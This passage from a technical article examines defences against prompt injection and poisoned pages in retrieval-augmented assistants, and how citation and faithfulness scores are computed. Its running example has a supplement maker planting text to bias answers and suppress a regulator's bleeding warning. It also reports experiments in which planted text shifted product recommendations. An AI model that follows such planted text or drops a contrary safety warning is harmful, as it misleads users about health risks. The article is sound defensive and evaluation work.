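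Repeating the user's request after each source did better, at 10.4%. The agents still completed nearly all their ordinary tasks. Part of the benefit may come from the benchmark's design, since repeating the request also repeats the name of the source that should settle the matter.

Developers can go further and warn the model that some sources may be manipulative. Li and colleagues tested a fixed warning of this kind on five models. With GPT-5.5, use of the manipulated page fell from 45% to 36%. But use of honest pages, measured against an answer written with no attack present, fell by twice as many points, from 90% to 72%. The other four models hardly changed in either respect, so developers can't assume that a warning tested on one model will have the same effect on another.

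The measure doesn't record which honest evidence the model left out. A model that uses fewer sources might drop a third favourable report, which would do no harm, or the only warning about bleeding.

### The Injection Paradox

Models can also overreact without any warning from the developer. In Paeng's earbud experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped recommending Edifier in most runs once one of the brand's four documents carried planted text, while the GPT models, including GPT-4o-mini, recommended it more. When the altered document was also longer, GPT-5.4 placed the earbuds in its top two in 82% of runs, up from 24%.

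The penalty appears to fall on the brand whose document contains the planted text. Paeng tested whether the planted text instead made Opus disregard all the documents and default to famous brands, by moving the text to a document about Apple's earbuds. Edifier's rate was then 46%, against 54% with clean documents, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment can't show whether the model identifies the brand itself or reacts to words that the brand's documents share.

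The direction of the effect also differed between Claude models. In a version with more exaggerated text, Haiku 4.5 recommended all three tested brands more often and Opus recommended them less often, though the drop for Samsung was small enough to be chance.

Paeng then tried four additions to the developer's instructions, to see whether any would bring Edifier back:

| Added instruction | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
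|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| The same, plus a specific warning about injections | 20% | 6% |
| Both warnings, plus a list of criteria to judge by | 34% | 6% |
| The list of criteria alone | 36% | 22% |
| *Clean documents, for comparison* | *54%* | *26%* |

None of the additions fully restored the original rate. Only the list of criteria, such as battery life and price, helped both models much, and on Sonnet the warnings seem to have cancelled its benefit. Telling the model what to look for worked better than giving it warnings. The developer of a health assistant could try a similar list, such as benefit, dose, side effects and interactions.

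That suggestion goes beyond the evidence. The documents were in Korean and covered one type of product, each of these conditions had 50 runs, and the researcher put all 40 documents into the prompt without a search step. But if the effect carries over to safety warnings, planted text would do the most harm on the page that holds the contrary evidence. A comment under the regulator's notice could lead the model to discount the notice, and a filter like SearchInject could withhold the whole page because of that comment.

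### Reading each source separately

The measures so far try to recognise planted text or weaken it. Another approach is to limit which results it can affect by processing each page in a separate call to the model. The maker's text can then distort only the result for its own page, because the calls that process other pages, such as the regulator's, don't include it.

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, works this way. In its simplest form it has four steps:

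1. The model answers the question from each page alone, or replies "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A page that repeats a word a hundred times still adds only one to the count.
3. The software discards keywords whose count falls below a threshold.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the pages again.

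In tests with one malicious page among ten, prompt injection succeeded 66% to 100% of the time against an undefended system and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues also proved that, with the small model Mistral-7B, RobustRAG's answers to 71% of a set of multiple-choice questions would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote on one of the ten pages. The models are old, but the proof technique doesn't depend on them. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long because of the extra calls.

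Having several models check each other does not work as well when they all read the same pages. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models from three vendors vote on answers, but gave all three the same pooled pages. When attackers controlled most of those pages, the models agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from isolation, not from using different vendors.

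### What a vote does to a lone warning

When the software combines the separate results, it can lose a finding that only one page reports. RobustRAG discards findings that appear in fewer answers than a threshold, which is the smaller of α × n and β. Here n is the number of pages that gave an answer, and α and β are settings. For long answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4. If all five pages about supplement X yield an answer, the threshold is 0.4 × 5 = 2. Three of the answers say that X improves sleep, so the software keeps that finding. Only the answer from the regulator's page mentions bleeding, so the software discards that finding.

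A defence against planted text has removed the warning without the maker having to plant anything. The model can't detect the omission because the final step uses only keywords.

The outcome depends on details that no user would see. Suppose the assistant asks about blood thinners as a separate question, and only the maker's and the regulator's pages address it. The threshold falls to 0.8, and both the bleeding warning and the maker's assurance pass. If one more page addresses the question, the threshold rises to 1.2 and the warning fails again. With the short-answer settings, where α is 0.2, a count of 1 would be enough even with all five pages, but then anything the maker planted would pass too.

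Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that RobustRAG can work only if useful clean pages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a person couldn't get the right answer from the pages alone. The bleeding question has one useful page and one malicious page, so it fails this condition. The argument about people seems too strong, though, because a person who read both pages would believe the regulator's page over the seller's based on who wrote them. RobustRAG counts pages regardless of who wrote them, so it discards the information that the authority definition depends on.

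A successor, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), restores some of that information. Like its predecessor, it has the model answer from each page alone. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. The writing model receives the full text of those pages, so it loses less detail than with keywords. With GPT-4o-mini and ordinary factual questions, one malicious page at the top of the results cut the accuracy of an undefended system from 67% to 31%. ReliabilityRAG scored 66% without the attack and 60% with it. It also wrote much better biographies than RobustRAG.

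Supplement X shows how this method works, with the five pages ranked in the order given earlier. The larger trial contradicts the maker, the small trial and the news report, which all say that X works. The regulator contradicts the maker's claim that X is safe. Two sets of three pages are free of contradictions. One contains the maker, the small trial and the news report, and the other has the regulator in place of the maker. The method breaks the tie in favor of higher-ranked pages, so it selects the first set, which contains the same three pages that the misleading answer cited.

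Had the maker ranked last, the regulator's warning would have survived. The larger trial loses either way, because three pages disagree with it.

The proof by Shen and colleagues assumes that honest pages seldom contradict each other. This is reasonable for their test questions, most of which have one right answer. A page that disagrees with all the others about a date, for example, is probably wrong. But honest pages about supplement X disagree because the trials did, so that case falls outside the proof and doesn't show a flaw in it. The paper also describes a version that weights each page, possibly by a reliability score. A developer could use it to give a regulator's page more weight than a shop's, although the experiments set the weights by search rank alone.

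*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to answer from every page. It represents combinations of pages as points in space and looks for the smallest region that holds more than half of them. With a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. The method targets false claims, not planted instructions, and it too relies on a clean majority. A correct warning that appears on only one page can be as far from the other pages as a false claim, so the method may exclude it.

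Votes among AI agents go wrong in the same way. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system in which several agents had to say whether a scan showed enlarged ventricles. The correct view came up in their discussion as a minority view, but the system counted votes instead of looking at the scan again. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that majority voting scores 0% by construction in cases like this, where most agents are wrong and a minority is right.

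Sources that are read separately can also be combined without a vote. Mohanty and colleagues describe Cordon-MAS, a system in which one model turns the pages into a list of claims, a second checks the claims against each other, and a third writes the answer from the claims that pass. The third model never sees the raw pages, so planted text can't reach it directly. Each question takes three or four model calls in a row. For the bleeding warning, the outcome depends on how the second model handles a claim that only one source makes. If it requires a second source, the warning is lost, as it would be in a vote. If it passes the claim on with the regulator's name attached, the third model can at least report it.

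## Whether each citation is valid

None of the defences used before the answer is written is reliable, so the finished answer needs checking too, and developers often start with its citations. Readers seldom check these themselves, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Software can check every link, but a single "citation score" may not show whether the source doesn't exist, the citation points to the wrong passage, or the passage doesn't support the claim.

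### Checking that the source exists

Checking a cited web page starts with requesting its address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for many thousands of addresses that models had cited. When a request failed, they looked the address up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and later gone offline. If not, they classed the address as hallucinated, meaning the model had probably made it up. The archive is incomplete, so a few of those pages may have been real.

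Many sites, especially academic publishers, block automated visitors, so a failed request doesn't prove that a page is missing. When the researchers opened 600 unclear cases in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A checker that treated every failed request as a sign of a fabricated citation would reject many good ones.

Across ten models and research agents, 5% to 18% of cited URLs did not open, and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. In a separate test of three models, medical questions had high failure rates, at 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models now have newer successors. Broken links are also fairly easy to fix. When the models could call a link-checking tool, fewer than 1% of the URLs in their final answers were confirmed as broken. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing URLs that the tool had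 flagged, and its failure rate was 7.5%.

An address or identifier can also open the wrong document. In an example from *CiteAnchor* (2026), a reference cites a survey on deploying language models efficiently, but the identifier in the reference opens a paper comparing two kinds of search. No bibliographic record has the survey's title, but other web pages repeat the made-up reference, so a search for the title still returns results. A checker that used GPT-5.6 Luna with web search got this case wrong. A sound check therefore compares the title and authors in the reference with those of the document that opens.

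Checking that a cited source exists is easier when the assistant gives each retrieved page an identifier in the prompt, because the software can reject any identifier it didn't supply.

### Checking that the pointer leads to the right passage

Even when a link to a forty-page document works, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) had models cite 100-word passages because people can check these more easily than whole pages. Some products are more precise, such as Anthropic's citation feature, which returns the exact character position of the supporting text (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Cited but Not Verified*).

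If a citation includes a quotation or a position in the source, ordinary software can check that the quoted words appear there, allowing for differences in spacing. This catches invented quotations, which Rao and colleagues list as a separate kind of failure and did not measure in their audit of addresses.

A match shows only that the words appear in the source. If a critic of supplement X writes that "the promise of mild side effects has no evidence behind it", a program searching for "mild side effects" would find the phrase and accept the citation, even though the critic disputes the claim.

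Numbers cause a similar problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers that AI research agents wrote using thousands of machine-written result entries as sources. Many entries contain the same value for different quantities, so the main difficulty is identifying which entry a claim refers to. If the maker's page gives 5 mg both as the dose of X and as the zinc content of each capsule, finding "5 mg" on the page does not confirm the dose.

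### Checking that the passage supports the claim

The last check is entailment, which takes a person or a judge model. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems supported by the US standards agency NIST, has a track for RAG systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes the track's prompt for judge models, which suggests putting "according to the citation" in front of the statement and checking whether the result is accurate.

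The test excludes the judge's own knowledge, which could lead it to approve a citation that doesn't support a claim just because the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, therefore has its judge give two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether all the available evidence does. The judge must not treat a failure to fetch a source as a contradiction.

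The same prompt tells the judge to ignore any instructions inside the sources. The judge reads the same pages as the model that wrote the answer, so text planted on the maker's page could influence both. But marking text as untrusted did little to protect the agents in Amazon's benchmark, and it may not protect a judge any better.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues built a benchmark called ALCE, whose two citation scores are still widely used. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims. ALCE treats each sentence as one claim, although a sentence can contain several.

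Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the text P entails the statement s, and 0 if it doesn't. For a statement s with a set of citations C:

- Recall(s) is 1 if C contains at least one citation and φ(all the passages in C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C joined together, s) = 1. In words, c can't support the statement alone, and the others can support it without c.
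- Precision(c) is 1 if Recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

A different answer about supplement X shows how the two can differ. It makes three claims:

1. The usual dose is one capsule, citing the maker's page.
2. X costs less per capsule than a rival product, citing the maker's price list, the rival's price list and a news report about sleep.
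3. X contains no gelatine, with no citation.

The first claim's one citation fully supports it. Neither price list entails the second claim alone, but together they do, so its recall is 1. Both price lists are relevant because the claim loses its support if either is removed. The news report is irrelevant because it can't support the claim, and the price lists support the claim without it. The third claim has no citation, so its recall is 0. Recall for the whole answer is 2/3, and precision is 3/4.

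ALCE has trouble with citations that support only part of a statement. If one passage supports all of a statement and another supports half of it, the second counts as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. If no combination of passages supports the whole statement, every citation on it scores 0. Gao and colleagues say their entailment model can't detect partial support, and that this makes precision lower than the score from human judgements. Their automatic verdicts matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

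A published precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing the formula used, because the choice of formula can affect it more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 outputs with ALCE's formulas and with revised ones. Precision was 39.5% with ALCE's formulas and 72.3% with the revised ones, while recall rose only from 23.7% to 26.1%.

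TREC weights citations by how well they support a sentence. A cited passage scores 1 if it supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none of it. Weighted precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has a citation that partly supports it, another has a citation that fully supports it, and the last has no citation. Precision is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5.

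One system in the 2024 track had a gap like this, scoring 0.698 on precision and 0.445 on recall. TREC judges only the first citation on each sentence, so the two scores can differ only if some sentences have no citation. This system's citations were among the better ones, but it left many sentences uncited.

The misleading answer about supplement X scores much higher. Suppose each page plainly states what the answer attributes to it. All four claims have full support, so ALCE recall is 4/4. Precision is 5/5, because the claim about sleep has two citations and each is enough alone. Under TREC's rule of judging only the first citation, the answer scores 4/4 on both measures.

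### How far graders agree

A citation score depends on the accuracy of the individual judgments behind it. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. For 22 of the questions, the assessors graded from scratch and gave the same grade as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. For the other 14, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement was 72%. Part of that increase probably comes from assessors accepting the grade they were shown.

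GPT-4o was also more lenient. When the assessors graded from scratch, they found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%.

The assessors also made mistakes. Another person regraded a sample of 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. Where the assessors had worked from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, and others seem to have relied on their own knowledge of the subject. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that shared only the sentence's theme. A second judge model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the regrader did, so two judge models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

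Many of these errors even out over a large number of answers. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems in similar orders, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means identical orders. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for longer questions and a newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B. The judge's scores for whole systems were close to the assessors', but its scores on individual questions varied more. A developer can reasonably use such a judge to choose between two systems, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, such as one about blood thinners.

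### What audits have found

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program then paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages, and checked whether each link opened. A judge model decided whether each page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

Six of the fourteen show the range:

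| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported the specific facts they were cited for. A reader who opens a few of the links could miss this, because all of them would work and nearly all would be on topic.

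More searching made the cited pages less likely to support what the models wrote. The share of GPT-5.4's sentences supported by the cited pages fell from 78.6% with at most two tool calls to 16.7% with up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts from different pages as the number of pages grows, though the experiment didn't test that explanation directly.

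The low figures need some caution. The paper calls the last column factual accuracy, but a sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a failing sentence can still be true. The program also counts a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. If the model meant the citation only for the last sentence, the earlier ones may fail unfairly. The researchers calibrated the judge by checking only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

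Even so, the supplement answer would be better cited than many honest reports, so a monitoring system that flags answers with poor citations would flag those reports first.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, people at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or wrong attributions. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue of any kind. For Gemini, 76% did, largely because of its sourcing.

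These are percentages of answers, and one bad attribution can be enough to make an answer count as flawed, so they can't be converted into citation precision. The audit is also more than a year old. Its advantage is that journalists graded the answers and could recognise a misleading attribution that a judge model might accept.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model can add citations as it writes, or a separate step can attach them to a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods of each kind on four datasets. It measures coverage as the share of the known correct citations that appear in the answer, and correctness as a combination of precision and recall.

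On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage. Citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and 74% coverage. On the ALCE questions, citing afterwards did better on both measures, with 42% correctness against 21% and 75% coverage against 37%. Two librarians also checked samples of the answers and found adequate support for every claim in 78% of those cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

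The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the methods also differed in training and in how they retrieved evidence. Nearly all of them ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a cleaner test. Two large models wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had a smaller model, trained for the purpose, add new ones to the same text. For the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8% and precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%. Mixtral's answers showed the same pattern, which is the reverse of the FEVER result. The evidence doesn't show that either citing while writing or citing afterwards is better in general.

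It matters more whether the model was given the sources before it wrote. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model was given the passages first. Many of the answers from memory were correct but did not closely match any retrieved passage. Even a close match is no evidence that the model based the sentence on that passage.

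The two approaches can be combined. Wu, Ko and colleagues, in *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, split a question into smaller ones and have a model answer each in one sentence, using a separate set of passages for each. Another model combines these sentences into a paragraph and marks where each part came from. A final check removes any passage that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to.

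Any step that looks for support can overlook evidence against a claim, whenever it runs. For example, if the claim is that side effects are mild, a program that keeps only supporting pages will keep a small trial that found mild side effects and discard a regulator's warning. The program works as its developer intended, but it removes the link that would have alerted the reader.

### CiteGuard

A judge model can be too strict as well as too lenient. Before building CiteGuard, a system for checking scientific citations, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on claims from published papers, together with the references their human authors had chosen. Every citation that GPT-4o approved was correct, but it approved only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when it saw the cited paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text. Small differences in terminology could make it reject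 a good reference.

CiteGuard approaches the problem from the other side. It hides the citation and searches for the paper that belongs there, so that the result can be compared with the paper cited. An earlier system, CiteAgent, did this by searching titles and abstracts and trying to open the PDF of a promising paper. CiteGuard adds three actions:

- It can ask for the sentences around the claim, in case the claim is unclear alone.
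- It can search the text of one particular paper.
- It can search the full text of every paper in the database at once, without needing a PDF.

The last of these helps when the evidence is deep inside a paper and the abstract doesn't mention it. It also helps when the PDF won't open. When that happened, CiteAgent often had to guess from the abstract.

Choi and colleagues tested both systems on 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed. Using GPT-4o, CiteAgent found the original reference for 35.4% of the excerpts and CiteGuard for 45.1%. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, CiteGuard reached 68.1%, close to the 69.2% people achieved. The gain from the new actions was much smaller in other fields. On biomedical excerpts, with both systems using Kimi-K2, CiteAgent scored 26.6% and CiteGuard 28.3%.

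A claim often has other good references besides the original one. When human experts also accepted other papers that gave equal or stronger evidence, the success rate of CiteGuard with GPT-4o rose from 45.1% to 62.9%. A checker that accepts only one particular source will therefore reject some valid citations.

For supplement X, a search like CiteGuard's could find better support for the claim about sleep than the small trial, if any existed. It might also find the larger trial, but would skip it because the search is for a paper that fits the claim, and the larger trial doesn't.

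### Hard cases

Suppose an answer says in one sentence that X improves sleep and is safe with blood thinners, and cites the small trial, which measured only sleep. ALCE scores the sentence 0 and TREC scores it 0.5. *CompareDR* labels it partial and has the judge explain which source supports which part. That explanation matters more than the score because the unsupported claim is about safety, and TREC would also give 0.5 to a sentence whose only unsupported detail was the colour of the capsules. Splitting the sentence into two claims before grading solves most of the problem.

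A claim can also be true and have the wrong source. If the answer warns about bleeding but cites the small trial, which doesn't mention it, the citation is invalid even though the warning is correct. Software that deletes every claim with an invalid citation would delete the warning. With separate verdicts on attribution and truth, as in *CompareDR*, the software could keep the warning and cite the regulator's page instead.

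Some cited pages repeat one another. In the supplement answer, the claim about sleep cites both the small trial and a news report about that trial. Each supports the claim alone, so ALCE counts both as precise. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim and readers may welcome them. That reasoning works if the sources are independent, but this news report relies on the trial, so citing it makes the claim look better established without adding evidence. To detect this, a checker has to trace each page back to the study or document it relies on, which neither ALCE nor TREC does.

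A citation can be valid even if someone has manipulated the page it links to, and this is the case closest to an attack. If the assistant repeats the maker's false retraction notice with a link, the citation passes all three checks, because the page exists, the link leads to the right sentence, and that sentence entails the claim. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports a similar problem with news. A link to propaganda can also work and fully support the sentence it follows.

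A rule about which sources are authoritative on a question would catch the false notice, but it would not flag the original supplement answer, because the maker is a proper source for the dose and the trial for its own results.

### Why the missing warning doesn't lower the score

Recall divides by the number of claims in the answer, and precision divides by the number of citations in it. The answer omits the regulator's warning, so neither total includes it. If the assistant adds the warning and cites it correctly, ALCE recall goes from 4/4 to 5/5 and precision from 5/5 to 6/6. Both are still 100%, so the misleading answer and the honest one get the same scores.

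Citation recall and precision can even be higher for the misleading answer, which omits the warning. Suppose the assistant includes the warning but overstates it, saying that X causes bleeding in everyone who takes blood thinners, when the regulator says only that it raises the risk. The judge finds that the page doesn't entail the claim, so recall drops to 4/5 and precision to 5/6. This answer scores lower than the one with no warning, even though it is safer for the reader.

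This becomes a practical problem when a developer uses the score to choose between drafts. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one set of questions, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the share of expected short answers that the text contained barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.2%. The questions had no planted text and no contrary evidence to suppress. If one of four drafts about supplement X included an imperfectly worded warning and the other three had none, the same selection would discard the warning.

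Gao and colleagues also showed that a system can get almost perfect citation recall and precision by copying the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. They detected this shortcut with a separate measure of correctness, which compares the answer with facts it should contain.

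## Whether the answer is faithful to its sources

Developers often report a "faithfulness" score beside the citation scores, but the word has two meanings. One is groundedness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The other is causal faithfulness, which means that the model wrote a claim because of the source, so removing the source would change the claim. Evaluation packages such as DeepEval and RAGAS use "faithfulness" to mean something close to groundedness, while researchers who study citations increasingly use it to mean causal faithfulness.

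A cited document can support a claim even if the model didn't use it to write the claim. For example, an answer might say that supplement X needs no prescription and cite the maker's page. The claim is grounded because the page supports it. But few supplements need a prescription, so the model could have written the sentence from what it learned in training, then attached the page because it agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

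A reader who only wants to know whether the claim is true can check the maker's page even if the model wrote the dose from memory. Writing from memory matters more if the maker corrects the page, because the model will go on giving the old dose.

### Scoring groundedness

The usual algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore the context that each claim lost in the split.
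3. Check each claim against the retrieved text.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

With φ again equal to 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise, a common version for an answer with claims c₁ to cₙ and a set of retrieved passages D is:

groundedness = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over d in D of φ(d, cᵢ)

The maximum is 1 if any passage supports the claim. Unlike citation recall, this score ignores citation markers, so a claim with a wrong or missing citation can still count as grounded.

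The second step, restoring the full claim, is easy to overlook. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an answer that calls the emperor penguin the "tallest" penguin in the world and attaches a citation to that one word. A checker can't verify "tallest" without the rest of the claim. "Side effects are mild" has to become "the side effects of supplement X are mild", or a passage about another product might appear to support it.

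Giving the checker the whole question and answer along with the claim may make its verdicts worse. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from model answers. All four open models they tested scored lower when the surrounding question and answer were included. Rewriting the claim so that it makes sense alone seems safer, provided the rewrite keeps qualifications such as "in healthy adults".

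The misleading answer about supplement X scores 4/4, because the retrieved pages support every claim in it.

### How accurate the checkers are

Either an entailment model or a general language model acting as a judge can carry out the third step. An entailment model is a fairly small model trained only to classify whether a passage entails a statement, contradicts it, or does neither.

The specialised model can be the better choice. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more errors to answers and measured how consistently each method's score fell. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that more errors always lowered the score. The correlation was −0.96 for a language model that split the answer into sentences combined with an entailment model that checked them, and −0.86 for the larger of two judge models working alone. The combined method's scores therefore followed the amount of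 error more closely, but this does not show that its verdict on any particular claim is right.

*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, compares judge models' individual verdicts with those of human annotators. On factual consistency, GPT-5.4 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 matched it 90.7%. The annotators' majority agreement rate was 91.8%, so the models have little room to improve on this test. The much lower agreement at TREC isn't comparable, because the TREC task had three grades and the DocScope task has two.

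A checker with accuracy near 91% can still be poor at catching unsupported claims. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, which covers eleven datasets of claims and documents, uses balanced accuracy, the average of the rate at which a checker accepts supported claims and the rate at which it rejects unsupported ones. *GauntletScore* (2026) warns that two checkers can reach the same balanced accuracy with different errors. For example, a lenient checker that accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 65% of unsupported ones has a balanced accuracy of 80%, as does a strict checker with those rates reversed.

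If both checkers judge 100 claims, 90 of which have support, the lenient one accepts about 86 of those 90 and wrongly accepts three or four of the other ten. It reports a groundedness score of 89%, which is close to the true 90% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The strict one misses hardly any unsupported claims, but it rejects so many supported ones that it reports 59%. A developer choosing a checker therefore needs to see both how often it accepts unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

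Niwa and colleagues also found that checkers did worse when they had to find the relevant content in a longer source or in several sources. Results on short passages therefore overstate how well a checker will perform on whole web pages.

### A score of 0.978 with no sources

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, May 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and DeepEval scored them with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the retrieval method, and rose to 0.978 when the system ran without any passages.

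The cause is the definition. Bal and Puhan introduce the metric as a test of whether the context supports every claim, but explain that DeepEval in fact scores the absence of contradiction. The two definitions differ in how they treat a claim that the sources neither support nor contradict:

| Definition | Formula | Score with no sources |
|---|---|---|
| Support | supported claims ÷ all claims | 0 |
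| Absence of contradiction | 1 − (contradicted claims ÷ all claims) | 1 |

With no sources, there was nothing for any claim to contradict, so every claim passed. The missing 0.022 is presumably judge error.

Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 an artefact and cite another metric as evidence. Relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question, was 0.287 without sources and at least 0.658 with them.

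They are less cautious about the scores with sources. They take values around 0.90 as a sign that telling the model to use only the passages suppressed invented facts. But an invented fact that no passage mentions would also pass this test. A score of 0.90 means that the judge found contradictions in about a tenth of the claims. It doesn't show how many of the rest had any support. The model used as the judge had also written the answers.

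If the assistant added that X has been on sale since 1998, and none of the five pages gave a date, the claim would lower a score based on support but not one based on contradiction. A buyer should find out which definition each vendor used before comparing two products' faithfulness scores.

### Removing a source and writing the answer again

Causal faithfulness is harder to check because a claim from the model's memory can be worded identically to one from a retrieved page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that checking it therefore requires looking inside the model. The paper uses activation patching, which alters internal values during a run to find the parts that influence a citation. Someone without access to the model's internals can still change the input and see whether the output changes.

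The simplest such experiment is a removal test. The tester deletes one source, has the model answer the same question again, and measures how much less often the claim appears. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) writes the effect of source d on claim c as a difference of two probabilities:

effect(d, c) = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

A tester who can't read probabilities from the model can estimate them from repeated runs, as in a test for suppression. If the assistant gives the dose of X in 20 of 20 answers when it has the maker's page and in 2 of 20 when it doesn't, the page's effect is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the model almost certainly took the dose from that page.

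Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, ran removal tests alongside two variations. They gave a model five passages and a question that required facts from more than one article. They then removed one passage, replaced it with another that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Condition | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA |
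|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.5% | 54% | 69% |
| Passage removed | 28.5% | 39% | 48% |
| Passage replaced | 27% | 37% | 49% |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5% | 51% | 67% |

Qwen lost about half of its correct answers on HotpotQA when Jain and Vedam removed a single passage. In a separate run with no passages, it got 22% right, so the removed passage accounted for most of the benefit of retrieval. Jain and Vedam preferred to remove passages that the model reported using and that the dataset listed as supporting evidence, so removing one at random would have a smaller effect.

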